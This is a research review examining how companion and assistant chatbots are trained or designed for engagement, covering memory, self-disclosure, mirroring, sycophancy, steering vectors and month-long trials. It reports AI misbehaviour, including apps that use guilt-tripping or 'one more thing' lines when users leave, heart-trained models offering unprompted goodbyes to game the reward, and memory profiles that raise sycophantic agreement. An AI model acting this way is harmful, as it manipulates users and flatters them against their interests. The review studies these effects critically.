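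Another Meta team trained for something closer to emotional language. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users react with a heart to about one in every thousand replies. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained versions of the assistant with different weights on this prediction, alongside helpfulness and safety.

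In a live test with at least a million user messages per version, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts, or roughly 1,280 per million replies, up from 1,000. Its tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model became affectionate without being told to, because affectionate replies got hearts.

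Training for hearts did not make the model better at keeping people talking. Users often give a heart to a warm goodbye, so the model started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in one case the assistant answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one, and the stronger version also scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

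Chai's labels penalise a goodbye while Meta's hearts reward one, so training for engagement and training for warmth can have opposite effects at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues suspect that the warmer tone increases engagement, but they report only hearts from their live test. They also found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but someone who already likes the assistant will probably do both, whatever its tone.

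### What companies gain

These papers show that at least some companies set out to maximise engagement, which was only an inference in the AI Accountability Lab's study of companion apps. Irvine and colleagues call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and Nie and colleagues define their goal as increasing the breadth and depth of use. Internal documents disclosed in lawsuits give more detail about what companies knew of the risks.

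Longer conversations are not always more profitable. At the time of Chai's tests, users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and enough of them used the whole allowance on one conversation to produce a visible spike in the data. Someone cut off in the middle of a story has a good reason to subscribe. But if the subscription fee is flat, each further message adds to the company's computing costs without bringing in more revenue. A company that relies on subscriptions should therefore care most about whether users come back, while one that sells advertising, as Meta does, has more reason to care about time spent as well. Chai still accepted some extra computing costs to lengthen conversations. Drafting four replies takes about four times as much computing as drafting one, and the company stopped at four partly because of the cost, even though sixteen would have lengthened conversations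 further.

Companies that sell emotional support have the same incentive, but can give a more respectable reason for it. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, repeatedly adjusts Ash's prompt to raise the share of users who return the next day. According to *SAGE* (2026), the paper that describes the method, clinicians review the proposed changes, and the company rejects any that do worse on its tests for safety or sycophancy. *SAGE* argues for retention as a target on the grounds that software can record it automatically, whereas many people don't fill in depression questionnaires. It adds that the symptoms of Ash's heavier users improve more, and that an app can't help people who have stopped using it.

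The last point is fair, and the checks go beyond those Chai described. But the link between use and improvement is as hard to interpret as the link between use and harm, since people may keep using the app because they feel better. Next-day retention is also an odd target for a support service, because someone who got what they needed from one conversation may not return the next day and would be counted as a loss.

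## Short experiments on memory, self-disclosure and farewells

Companies' live tests show what customers do, but they usually change the whole model at once. University researchers more often change only one feature of the chatbot, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference. Their experiments are less realistic, though, because participants are mostly paid adults who talk to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes and then fill in a questionnaire. The main exception is the experiments on farewells, which also timed how long people stayed.

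### Promising to remember

Social penetration theory predicts that people will confide more in a chatbot that has a memory. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested a similar idea with 127 American adults, who each had two short conversations with a chatbot about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a "friendly companion" that would remember what they told it, and to the rest as a "friendly stranger" that would not. One conversation covered loneliness and lost relationships, and the other covered books, sport, music and cooking. The researchers randomised which came first.

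The results depended on which topic came first. Among people who began with loneliness, those who talked to the stranger felt more comfortable disclosing things than those who talked to the companion (5.9 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale). Among people who began with hobbies, comfort hardly differed, but those who talked to the companion had a stronger wish to continue after both the first conversation (5.5 against 4.4) and the second (5.2 against 4.3). They also enjoyed the second conversation more (5.7 against 4.8). This fits the theory fairly well, since friends usually exchange harmless facts before painful ones. A girl who joins Captain Rowan for a space adventure, and only weeks later mentions that she is lonely, is following the order in which the remembering chatbot did better.

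However, people's wish to continue already differed after the first conversation, when the companion had nothing to remember yet, so they were responding to how the chatbot described itself. Even on the second day, the companion's memory consisted mainly of showing the old conversation above the new one. The questions followed a script, and a language model wrote only the acknowledgements between them. The stranger's promise to forget wasn't quite true either, because the researchers logged everyone's messages to fix technical faults and count words. A chatbot's claim to forget can evidently put people at ease even when their messages are kept.

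Some of the differences are also uncertain, because each comparison involves only about 32 people per group. With the two orders combined, people still felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the stranger (6.0 against 5.5), but the differences in enjoyment and in the wish to continue are no longer significant. People also didn't write more to the companion. Its users averaged 71 words per conversation and the stranger's users 84, a difference that could be due to chance.

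### What a working memory changes

In *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, Cox (2024) had 169 people talk to a health chatbot over three weeks. One version never mentioned earlier conversations, another quoted people's earlier answers word for word, and a third paraphrased them. Participants rated both versions that mentioned earlier conversations as more intelligent and more engaging, but the exact quotations raised privacy concerns. The engagement ratings don't show whether anyone used the chatbot more.

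People notice when a robot or chatbot has memory, but that doesn't necessarily make them feel closer to it. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 people talked to robots with and without memory. Memory sharply raised their ratings of the robots' recall and awareness of their preferences, but ratings of how natural the conversation felt rose much less. In *Tailored to you*, closeness grew in every group over repeated sessions, and people whose chatbot had memory felt no closer on average than the control group (4.18 against 4.16). This result fits poorly with social penetration theory. Closeness also rose between the two sessions that Cox and colleagues ran, for the stranger as well as the companion, so repeated contact with the same chatbot may explain much of the increase.

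*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* may explain why the effect of memory is hard to find. Twenty-four university students had ten daily voice conversations, each about five minutes long, with InteLLA, an agent that looks up fragments of past conversations and opens each session by mentioning the last one. After every session, the students rated how well it remembered them, how comfortable they felt telling it things, and how much they enjoyed talking to it.

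When students had enjoyed a session more than usual, or felt more familiar with the agent, they rated its memory higher the next time, although they used the same memory system throughout. On the seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived memory in turn predicted 0.165 points more comfort with disclosure in the next session, and each point of comfort went with 0.497 points more enjoyment of that session. The indirect effect of perceived memory on enjoyment was therefore 0.165 × 0.497 ≈ 0.08 points. Once the analysis took disclosure into account, perceived memory had practically no link with later enjoyment (0.005 points).

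The effect is small and may not be causal, because there was no comparison group without the memory feature. Half of the memory score came from a question about whether the agent "understands me", which people may well have answered based on the relationship as a whole. The interviews make the mechanism more believable. One student said that being called by name made the conversation feel like a continuation of the previous day's. Another gave up on building a relationship after InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat, and from then on used it for speaking practice. A memory that fails may therefore be worse for attachment than no memory, because people don't expect an agent without one to recall such details.

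### A chatbot that confides

Rowan's "My heart sank when I read that" discloses a feeling, though an invented one. In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested whether such disclosures lead people to disclose things in return. They randomly assigned 372 people to talk with one of four versions of a chatbot about films and the COVID-19 pandemic. The first version stated only facts about itself, such as that it remembered watching *Titanic*. The second added opinions, and the third also added feelings, such as that good films relaxed it after a long day's work. The fourth began with facts and went deeper only after the user did.

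People tended to answer in kind. They voiced opinions and feelings more often after the chatbot had voiced its own, although they usually stayed a level or two below it. Their replies also got longer:

| The chatbot's last remark contained | Reply length, films | Reply length, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Only facts | 6.7 words | 9.7 words |
| An opinion | 8.5 words | 11.5 words |
| A feeling | 8.9 words | 12.4 words |

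Most of the extra length came with the opinions, and the further gain from feelings was not statistically significant. Hardy and colleagues had also found that people gave slightly longer answers when a smart speaker offered a personal opinion. A chatbot that expresses any point of view may get people to say more, with emotional language mattering less.

The evidence on depth of disclosure is somewhat weaker than it looks. Liang and colleagues classified users' sentences with software that counted an exclamation mark or a "wow" as emotional disclosure. They also pooled turns from different conversations, so part of the difference may reflect what the chatbot was asking about when it expressed a feeling. The more open versions also wrote longer messages, which alone could prompt longer answers.

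The ratings are easier to interpret because they compare randomly assigned versions. People rated the version with feelings as warmer than the factual one on both topics. They found it more engaging than the factual version when they talked about films, and more engaging than the version with opinions when they talked about the pandemic, perhaps because an opinion about lockdown without any sympathy sounds cold. They also rated its recommendations more favourably than those from the version with opinions, but were no more likely to say they would follow them.

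One exchange suggests that a chatbot's made-up personal details can prompt users to talk about themselves even when they don't believe the chatbot. The chatbot said it had been stuck at its house for a week and asked how the user was passing the time. The user replied, "I didn't know chatbots had a house!" and then described working, reading and repeatedly letting the dog in and out.

### Few experiments on mirroring

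Researchers have run few experiments that isolate mirroring, and those few don't suggest that it has a strong effect. In the most direct one, *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half, the chatbot used a friendly, moderately formal style throughout. For the other half, software analysed small words, such as pronouns and articles, in the user's last five messages before each reply. It then instructed the model to match the user's style, for example by being casual and sociable with a user who wrote that way.

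People found the steady version more satisfying, more personal and more human-like. They even thought it adapted to them more (4.1 out of 5, against 3.7 for the version that actually adapted). It also scored higher on engagement, trust and rapport, but not significantly. Brandt and Wang suspect that a chatbot whose style changes from one message to the next seems to have no settled personality. If that is right, mirroring users' style undermines the consistent persona that defines a character chatbot.

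But this was a poor test of whether close mirroring works. Averaged over the whole conversation, the adaptive version matched users' language no better than the steady version did. Its only advantage was that its match stayed level, while the steady version's slowly declined. So participants were comparing a stable style with a changeable one. The experiment also didn't test a chatbot that echoes a user's mood or opinions, which is what people usually worry about.

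The fourth chatbot in the experiment by Liang and colleagues came a little closer to mirroring, because it matched how deeply the user disclosed. On both films and the pandemic, people rated it as less warm than the chatbot that talked about its feelings from the start, perhaps because it always waited for them to disclose first. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) went further by testing mental health chatbots that imitate the user, and found no significant improvement in people's motivation or acceptance. In *Mind the Style* (2026), which looked at imitation in the other direction, people doing a short navigation task hardly picked up the chatbot's way of writing.

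Mirroring people's opinions may have a stronger effect than mirroring their style. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which agreeing with users increased their trust in chatbots that were otherwise not very friendly. Companion chatbots also mirror users' moods in real conversations. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that the anger they expressed rose with the user's but stayed at a lower level. It is still unknown whether matching someone's mood keeps them talking for longer.

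### How memory encourages agreement

A chatbot can mirror people's opinions better if it has a record of them. To test whether memory makes models more sycophantic, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They adapted ten personal dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and gave them to five models. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

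| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

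For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations behind it, so knowing more about the user can't be the only cause of the extra agreement. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the models responded to it by siding with the user. Similarly, when Behnam and colleagues labelled old messages "memories", the models brought up the past more often, so the wording around a memory seems to matter about as much as its content. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change in either condition, so memory doesn't always have this effect.

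A larger test found a smaller average effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement and counted only agreement that the situation did not justify. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised such agreement by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different user also raised it, while long analytical texts slightly lowered it. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the presence of any personal conversation, even another user's.

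The same team examined two explanations of sycophancy that do not involve memory. The first, suggested by JCOTS, is that human raters teach models to flatter by rewarding agreeable replies. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply slightly more often, but in many cases the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The second is that automated judges reward agreement when developers ask them to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. When the team trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised such values, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when trained with rules that de-emphasised them. The effect is modest, and the team had picked values that seemed likely to produce it, but it suggests that training a chatbot to be warm can make it more agreeable as a side effect.

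*PersistBench* (2026) shows that stored notes about a user's strong beliefs, self-image or claimed expertise are risky, because a model may echo them without being asked to. Its test cases pair such notes with neutral questions. Suppose Rowan's software has noted that the girl thinks her classmates are fake. If she asks a month later whether to go to a party, that note may influence the answer even though she didn't mention it. The tests show that memory can make a model agree more, but they don't show that people talk to it for longer as a result.

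### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The best evidence that a particular kind of reply keeps people talking comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025). The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. A farewell appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in long conversations, and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. A tactic that works only when people say goodbye therefore can't be used in most conversations, but it can be used in many of the longest.

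The team then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
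| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The share of manipulative replies falls to 31% (374 of 1,200) when Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, is included. The apps were real, but a language model wrote the user's side of what the abstract calls "real farewells".

The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. Others implied that the companion would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. About one in eight described physically holding the user back. "I exist solely for you" is hard to excuse in an app that teenagers use, and is more troubling than "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say.

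De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, but their audit can't show that anyone designed the replies to do so, and they list the origin of the behaviour as a question for future research. Training for engagement is an obvious possible cause, but Chai, whose published method penalised any reply after which the user left, had the lowest rate of the five. It may have changed its method since 2023. The personas are another possible cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character described as a jealous boyfriend will object when the user leaves, even if no company trained the model to do so.

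### One more thing

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes. They then saw a message saying their required time was over and they should send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time after the goodbye | Average messages sent |
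|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five lines kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The paper's claim that such replies boost engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after "one more thing". That line led people to send about three and a half more short messages, 15 words in total, and to stay 82 seconds longer. The multiple is large because at least three-quarters of the people who got a friendly goodbye sent nothing more.

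The most effective of the five lines was also the least emotional, an open-ended statement with no claim of needing the user. Jessie's most emotional plea, about existing only for the user, had the smallest effect. Emotional language did keep people a little longer, but withholding something worked much better.

The effects could be smaller or larger outside the laboratory. Participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and with a paid task nearly finished, they may have had no pressing reason to leave. Someone who is late for dinner might ignore Jessie. But the participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same character for months may find it harder to leave.

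### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and tested which feelings could explain the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing" on time, messages and words. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five lines, but not the increase in time, which suggests that annoyed people typed a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement. Because participants reported these feelings after the conversation, the analysis can show that some feelings were associated with staying, but not that they caused people to stay.

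A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, gives firmer support. It compared only "one more thing" with the friendly goodbye, after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but how much people expected to enjoy continuing stayed at about 57. So it made them want to continue without making them expect to enjoy it more. This is a mild version of Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, although curiosity about one sentence is much weaker than a craving.

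The line worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15. People evidently don't need to be attached to a chatbot to stay a moment longer, and the tactic works without memory or shared history. Pleas such as "I need you" may depend more on a relationship, since guilt usually does, but the experiment did not include them.

The team also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite, and one reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough". Another told her, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Heyselaar found that people are no longer polite to desktop computers, but many still seem to be polite to a chatbot that claims to have feelings. That politeness alone could lead someone who finds it hard to be rude, as many teenagers do, to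 say goodbye several times.

### The cost to the company

A company that uses these tactics risks annoying its customers. In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange in which an imaginary app answered a goodbye with either a neutral reply or one of Jessie's five lines. They then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app, how likely to criticise it to others, and how much the company deserved legal consequences.

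The two most aggressive lines did badly on every measure. Intention to stop using the app averaged 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it said it existed only for the user, compared with 46 for the neutral reply. Ratings of whether the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 to 37 and 31, respectively. "You're just going to leave?" made people more inclined to quit and complain, but did not affect their views on legal consequences. "You're leaving already?" made them hold the company somewhat more liable (66 against 58), although the paper's discussion describes the line as free of significant risk.

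"One more thing" had no significant negative effect on any measure. People recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to mind. A company that tested all five lines would find that this one keeps people longest and is least likely to drive them away, and could choose it without intending to manipulate anyone.

These are reactions to a single message in an app that doesn't exist, so they can't show whether real customers would leave. Some real reactions emerged by accident after the first experiment, when a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit. Others there called her "clingy" and "whiny", and one was reminded of an abusive former partner. It's also unclear how long the milder trick would keep working, because none of these experiments used it on the same person twice. If Rowan had one more thing to say every night, the girl might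 learn to ignore him, or come to expect it and stay up for it. None of the experiments included anyone her age.

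## Month-long randomised trials with adults

Jessie's farewells kept people chatting for a minute or two, but worries about character chatbots concern months of use. Several teams have asked adults to talk to a chatbot for two to four weeks and compared them with adults who had a different chatbot or none. These trials show how people's reactions change as the novelty wears off. Most reveal little about how much people would choose to use a chatbot, because the researchers decided how often and roughly how long everyone talked.

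*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative of these trials, with 2,028 British adults whose age, gender and race matched the census. The team, mostly from Oxford University and the British government's AI Security Institute, independently varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, whether people talked about their feelings or about British politics, and whether the chatbot had a memory.

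### Changing warmth by degrees

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the warmth of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, by changing its internal calculations. Telling a model in its prompt to be "moderately warm" would be imprecise, because different models respond to those words differently and a user can ask for another manner. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers to the next. These numbers carry information about the text's meaning and tone, so adding the right numbers partway through can shift the tone of what the model writes next.

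To find those numbers, the team assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. A training program then used them to search for a single list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector at the model's 31st layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The formula is h′ = h + λv, where h is the layer's normal values, v is the steering vector and λ sets the strength. The model behaves as usual when λ is 0. Setting λ to 0.5 adds half the vector, and setting it to −1 subtracts the whole vector.

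Suppose Captain Rowan ran on this model and the girl told him about her chemistry test. At −1, he might reply that students can usually retake a test and ask which topics were hard. At 0.5, he might say, "Ugh, that's rough. Want to tell me what happened?" At 1, he might add that he had been worrying about her all day and once cried over his own navigator's exam.

Steering gave the team better control than prompts would have. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, one full step of λ moved Llama by 2.4 points, while an equivalent change in the prompt moved OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.8. In simulated conversations, a user's request to "talk to me like we're close friends" moved prompted models by about four points and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test with 297 people, participants noticed the rising warmth and did not find the replies less coherent.

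However, the vector changed several things at once. The team trained it on humour, displays of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. It also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People with a warmer chatbot therefore probably had a more agreeable one too, and the trial can't separate the effect of emotional language from the effect of mirroring users' opinions.

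### Four weeks of conversations

Each participant talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions had five levels of warmth: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The main results compare the two positive levels (the "warm" chatbots) with the two negative ones (the "cold" chatbots). The cold chatbots were deliberately impersonal, so this contrast is bigger than the one between a warm chatbot and an ordinary assistant.

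| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm chatbots compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
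| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

The warm chatbots' advantage in rated engagingness shrank over the month, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues found that people got used to the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and grew to like the cold ones, which had seemed dull at first and whose ratings rose by 0.19. The second effect accounts for slightly more than half of the change. A company that trains a chatbot on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people value warmth later. Meta's paid annotators could easily have made this mistake, although Meta also tested its later versions on real users.

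By contrast, "separation distress", the paper's main measure of attachment, rose in every group by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. It was measured by agreement with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Over the same period, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction.

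Sadness at an ending is weak evidence of craving, though craving remains a possible explanation. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot for good, and people can be sad that something is ending without craving more of it. The increased wish for AI companionship is better evidence because the team adjusted for the answers participants gave before the trial, but people who report that wish on a questionnaire may not act on it. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to that wish a month later.

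At the end of the trial, participants learned that the team was about to shut down the servers, and could either stay to say goodbye to their chatbot or leave at once for the same pay. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness than those who left (66 points against 36). Yet people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to stay than people with cold ones, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. Almost 16% of those users felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, perhaps because it replied to their farewell in an impersonal, automated way. Warmth therefore had a less clear effect on this behaviour than on questionnaire answers.

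### The strongest dose did not have the most effect

People found the chatbot most engaging at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5). Their attachment to it, their sense of it as a friend and their wish for future companionship also peaked there. At full strength, they liked the chatbot less and felt less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the unease that people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. The result also agrees with the farewell experiment, where Jessie's most emotional plea kept people for the shortest time of the five manipulative lines.

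The team used an automated judge to score replies from 100 existing models on the same scale. Models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023, and the median model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28. General assistants without a persona had therefore already moved much of the way towards the level with the largest effects.

The peak may differ for people who choose a romantic or fictional companion, because they have different expectations of a chatbot. The participants were a cross-section of British adults who took part for the pay, and many may have found a chatbot's declarations of affection embarrassing.

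### One more person in every 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants whose wanting and liking had diverged. A statistical model estimated whether each person's enjoyment of the chatbot and sadness at the end of each week had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% enjoyed the chatbot more without becoming sadder, and 23% became sadder while enjoying it less. The researchers treat the last pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming.

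They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

A figure of one in 23 means a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points (1 ÷ 23). Since 23% of all participants showed the pattern, that is roughly 25 in 100 people with a warm chatbot and 21 in 100 with a cold one. The figure was one in 11, a difference of about 9 points, when people who had a warm chatbot and emotional topics were compared with those who had a cold chatbot and political topics.

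"Harm" is too strong a word for what the team measured. The pattern depends only on the direction of each change, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as much as someone with large changes. People could show the pattern without losing sleep, neglecting friends or failing to cut down, which are the signs that distinguish emotional dependence from attachment. About a fifth of people showed it even with a chatbot designed to be emotionally distant, which suggests that much of it reflects boredom with the conversations and mild regret that a paid study was ending. The difference between the warm and cold chatbots is less likely to be due to chance, so it is still worth taking seriously as an early warning sign, but it does not measure the rate of addiction.

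### Wellbeing, topics and memory

After a month, people who talked to a warm chatbot had about the same emotional and social health, on average, as people who talked to a cold one. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. For social health the estimate was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. These ranges rule out all but very small average effects from conversations of this length. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this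 benefit shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner for some outcomes. People who discussed their feelings wanted AI companionship 7.5 points more than those who discussed politics, and scored 8.6 points higher on reliance. Part of the reliance gap comes from the measure, because one of its two questions was whether people had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice, and a debate about housing policy offers less to act on. Those who discussed their feelings also finished with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

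Talking about feelings did not necessarily hurt the emotional group. They were about as well off as people who had only one session, while the political group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they would have got from discussing something else. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

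Half of the participants had a chatbot with a memory. After each conversation, another model summarised facts about the user and the user's preferences and emotions, and the software added these summaries to later prompts with an instruction to use them. Participants whose chatbot had a memory gave an average of 84 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the others. But memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It did move them 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, about a fifth of the effect of warmth, and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious.

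Social penetration theory predicts that memory should bring people closer to a chatbot. This is the largest test of that prediction so far, and it provides little support for it. One reason may be that warmth makes a chatbot seem to remember people even when it doesn't. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. Another possibility is that summaries of short daily chats contain little worth recalling. A chatbot that brings up a bereavement from six months earlier might have a stronger effect, but a month-long trial can't test that.

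### Use that people chose

None of these results shows that warmth makes people use a chatbot more. Kirk and colleagues set the length of the conversations, paid a fixed £12 an hour and added bonuses for completing each week. Of the people who started, 91% reached the final session. The researchers measured engagement with a rating on a scale from "boring" to "engaging". With this design, the trial could not have found an increase in use even if the warm chatbots would otherwise have caused one.

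*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, for which the model was prompted to be more expressive in intonation and wording. The last three columns show how the voice groups differed from the text group after four weeks, after adjusting for starting scores and time spent.

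| Version of ChatGPT | Minutes a day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

People spent longer with either voice than with text, but speaking and listening take longer than typing and reading. Comparing the two voices is a better test of emotional expression, and daily use differed by 36 seconds between them. Text users averaged less than the required five minutes, so most participants were probably completing a task and then stopping. Someone who enjoys an expressive voice at home might behave quite differently.

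Loneliness and dependence were very slightly lower with the voices. Adjusting for time spent makes these differences harder to interpret, because the voices changed how long people talked. If an engaging voice did some harm by making conversations longer, the adjustment would hide part of that harm.

Fang and colleagues also randomly assigned the topics. Participants who answered a personal question each day ended up slightly lonelier, but also slightly less emotionally dependent, than those who talked about whatever they liked. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance after emotional conversations, but their comparison group was told to debate politics. People who can choose their own topics may bring the chatbot the problems they want help with, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about dependence.

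In the same trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Usage time was not randomly assigned, however, so this result is a correlation, and lonely people may talk for longer. Dependence was also low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The clearest evidence on voluntary use comes from what participants did after the researchers stopped paying them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 American adults spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing the *New York Times* word games. Four weeks after that period ended, 14 of the 65 respondents in the Replika group said they had used it again, and six were still using it. Of the 65 respondents in the games group, 40 said they had played again, and 26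 were still playing.

Replika, a leading companion app with a persona, emotional language and a memory, was far less habit-forming than Wordle, at least for people who had not sought it out. This is somewhat reassuring about how these features affect people in general, but less so about people who seek out companions. Six out of 65 would also be a substantial number of people if the same proportion held across an app's millions of potential users. Because the trial compared two whole products, it can't show whether Replika would have kept more or fewer people without its emotional language.

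### Agreement without extra warmth

In a three-week trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 American adults were randomly assigned to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so the trial separated affirmation from tone, which the steering vector had combined. People in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters, such as relationships and habits, every other day.

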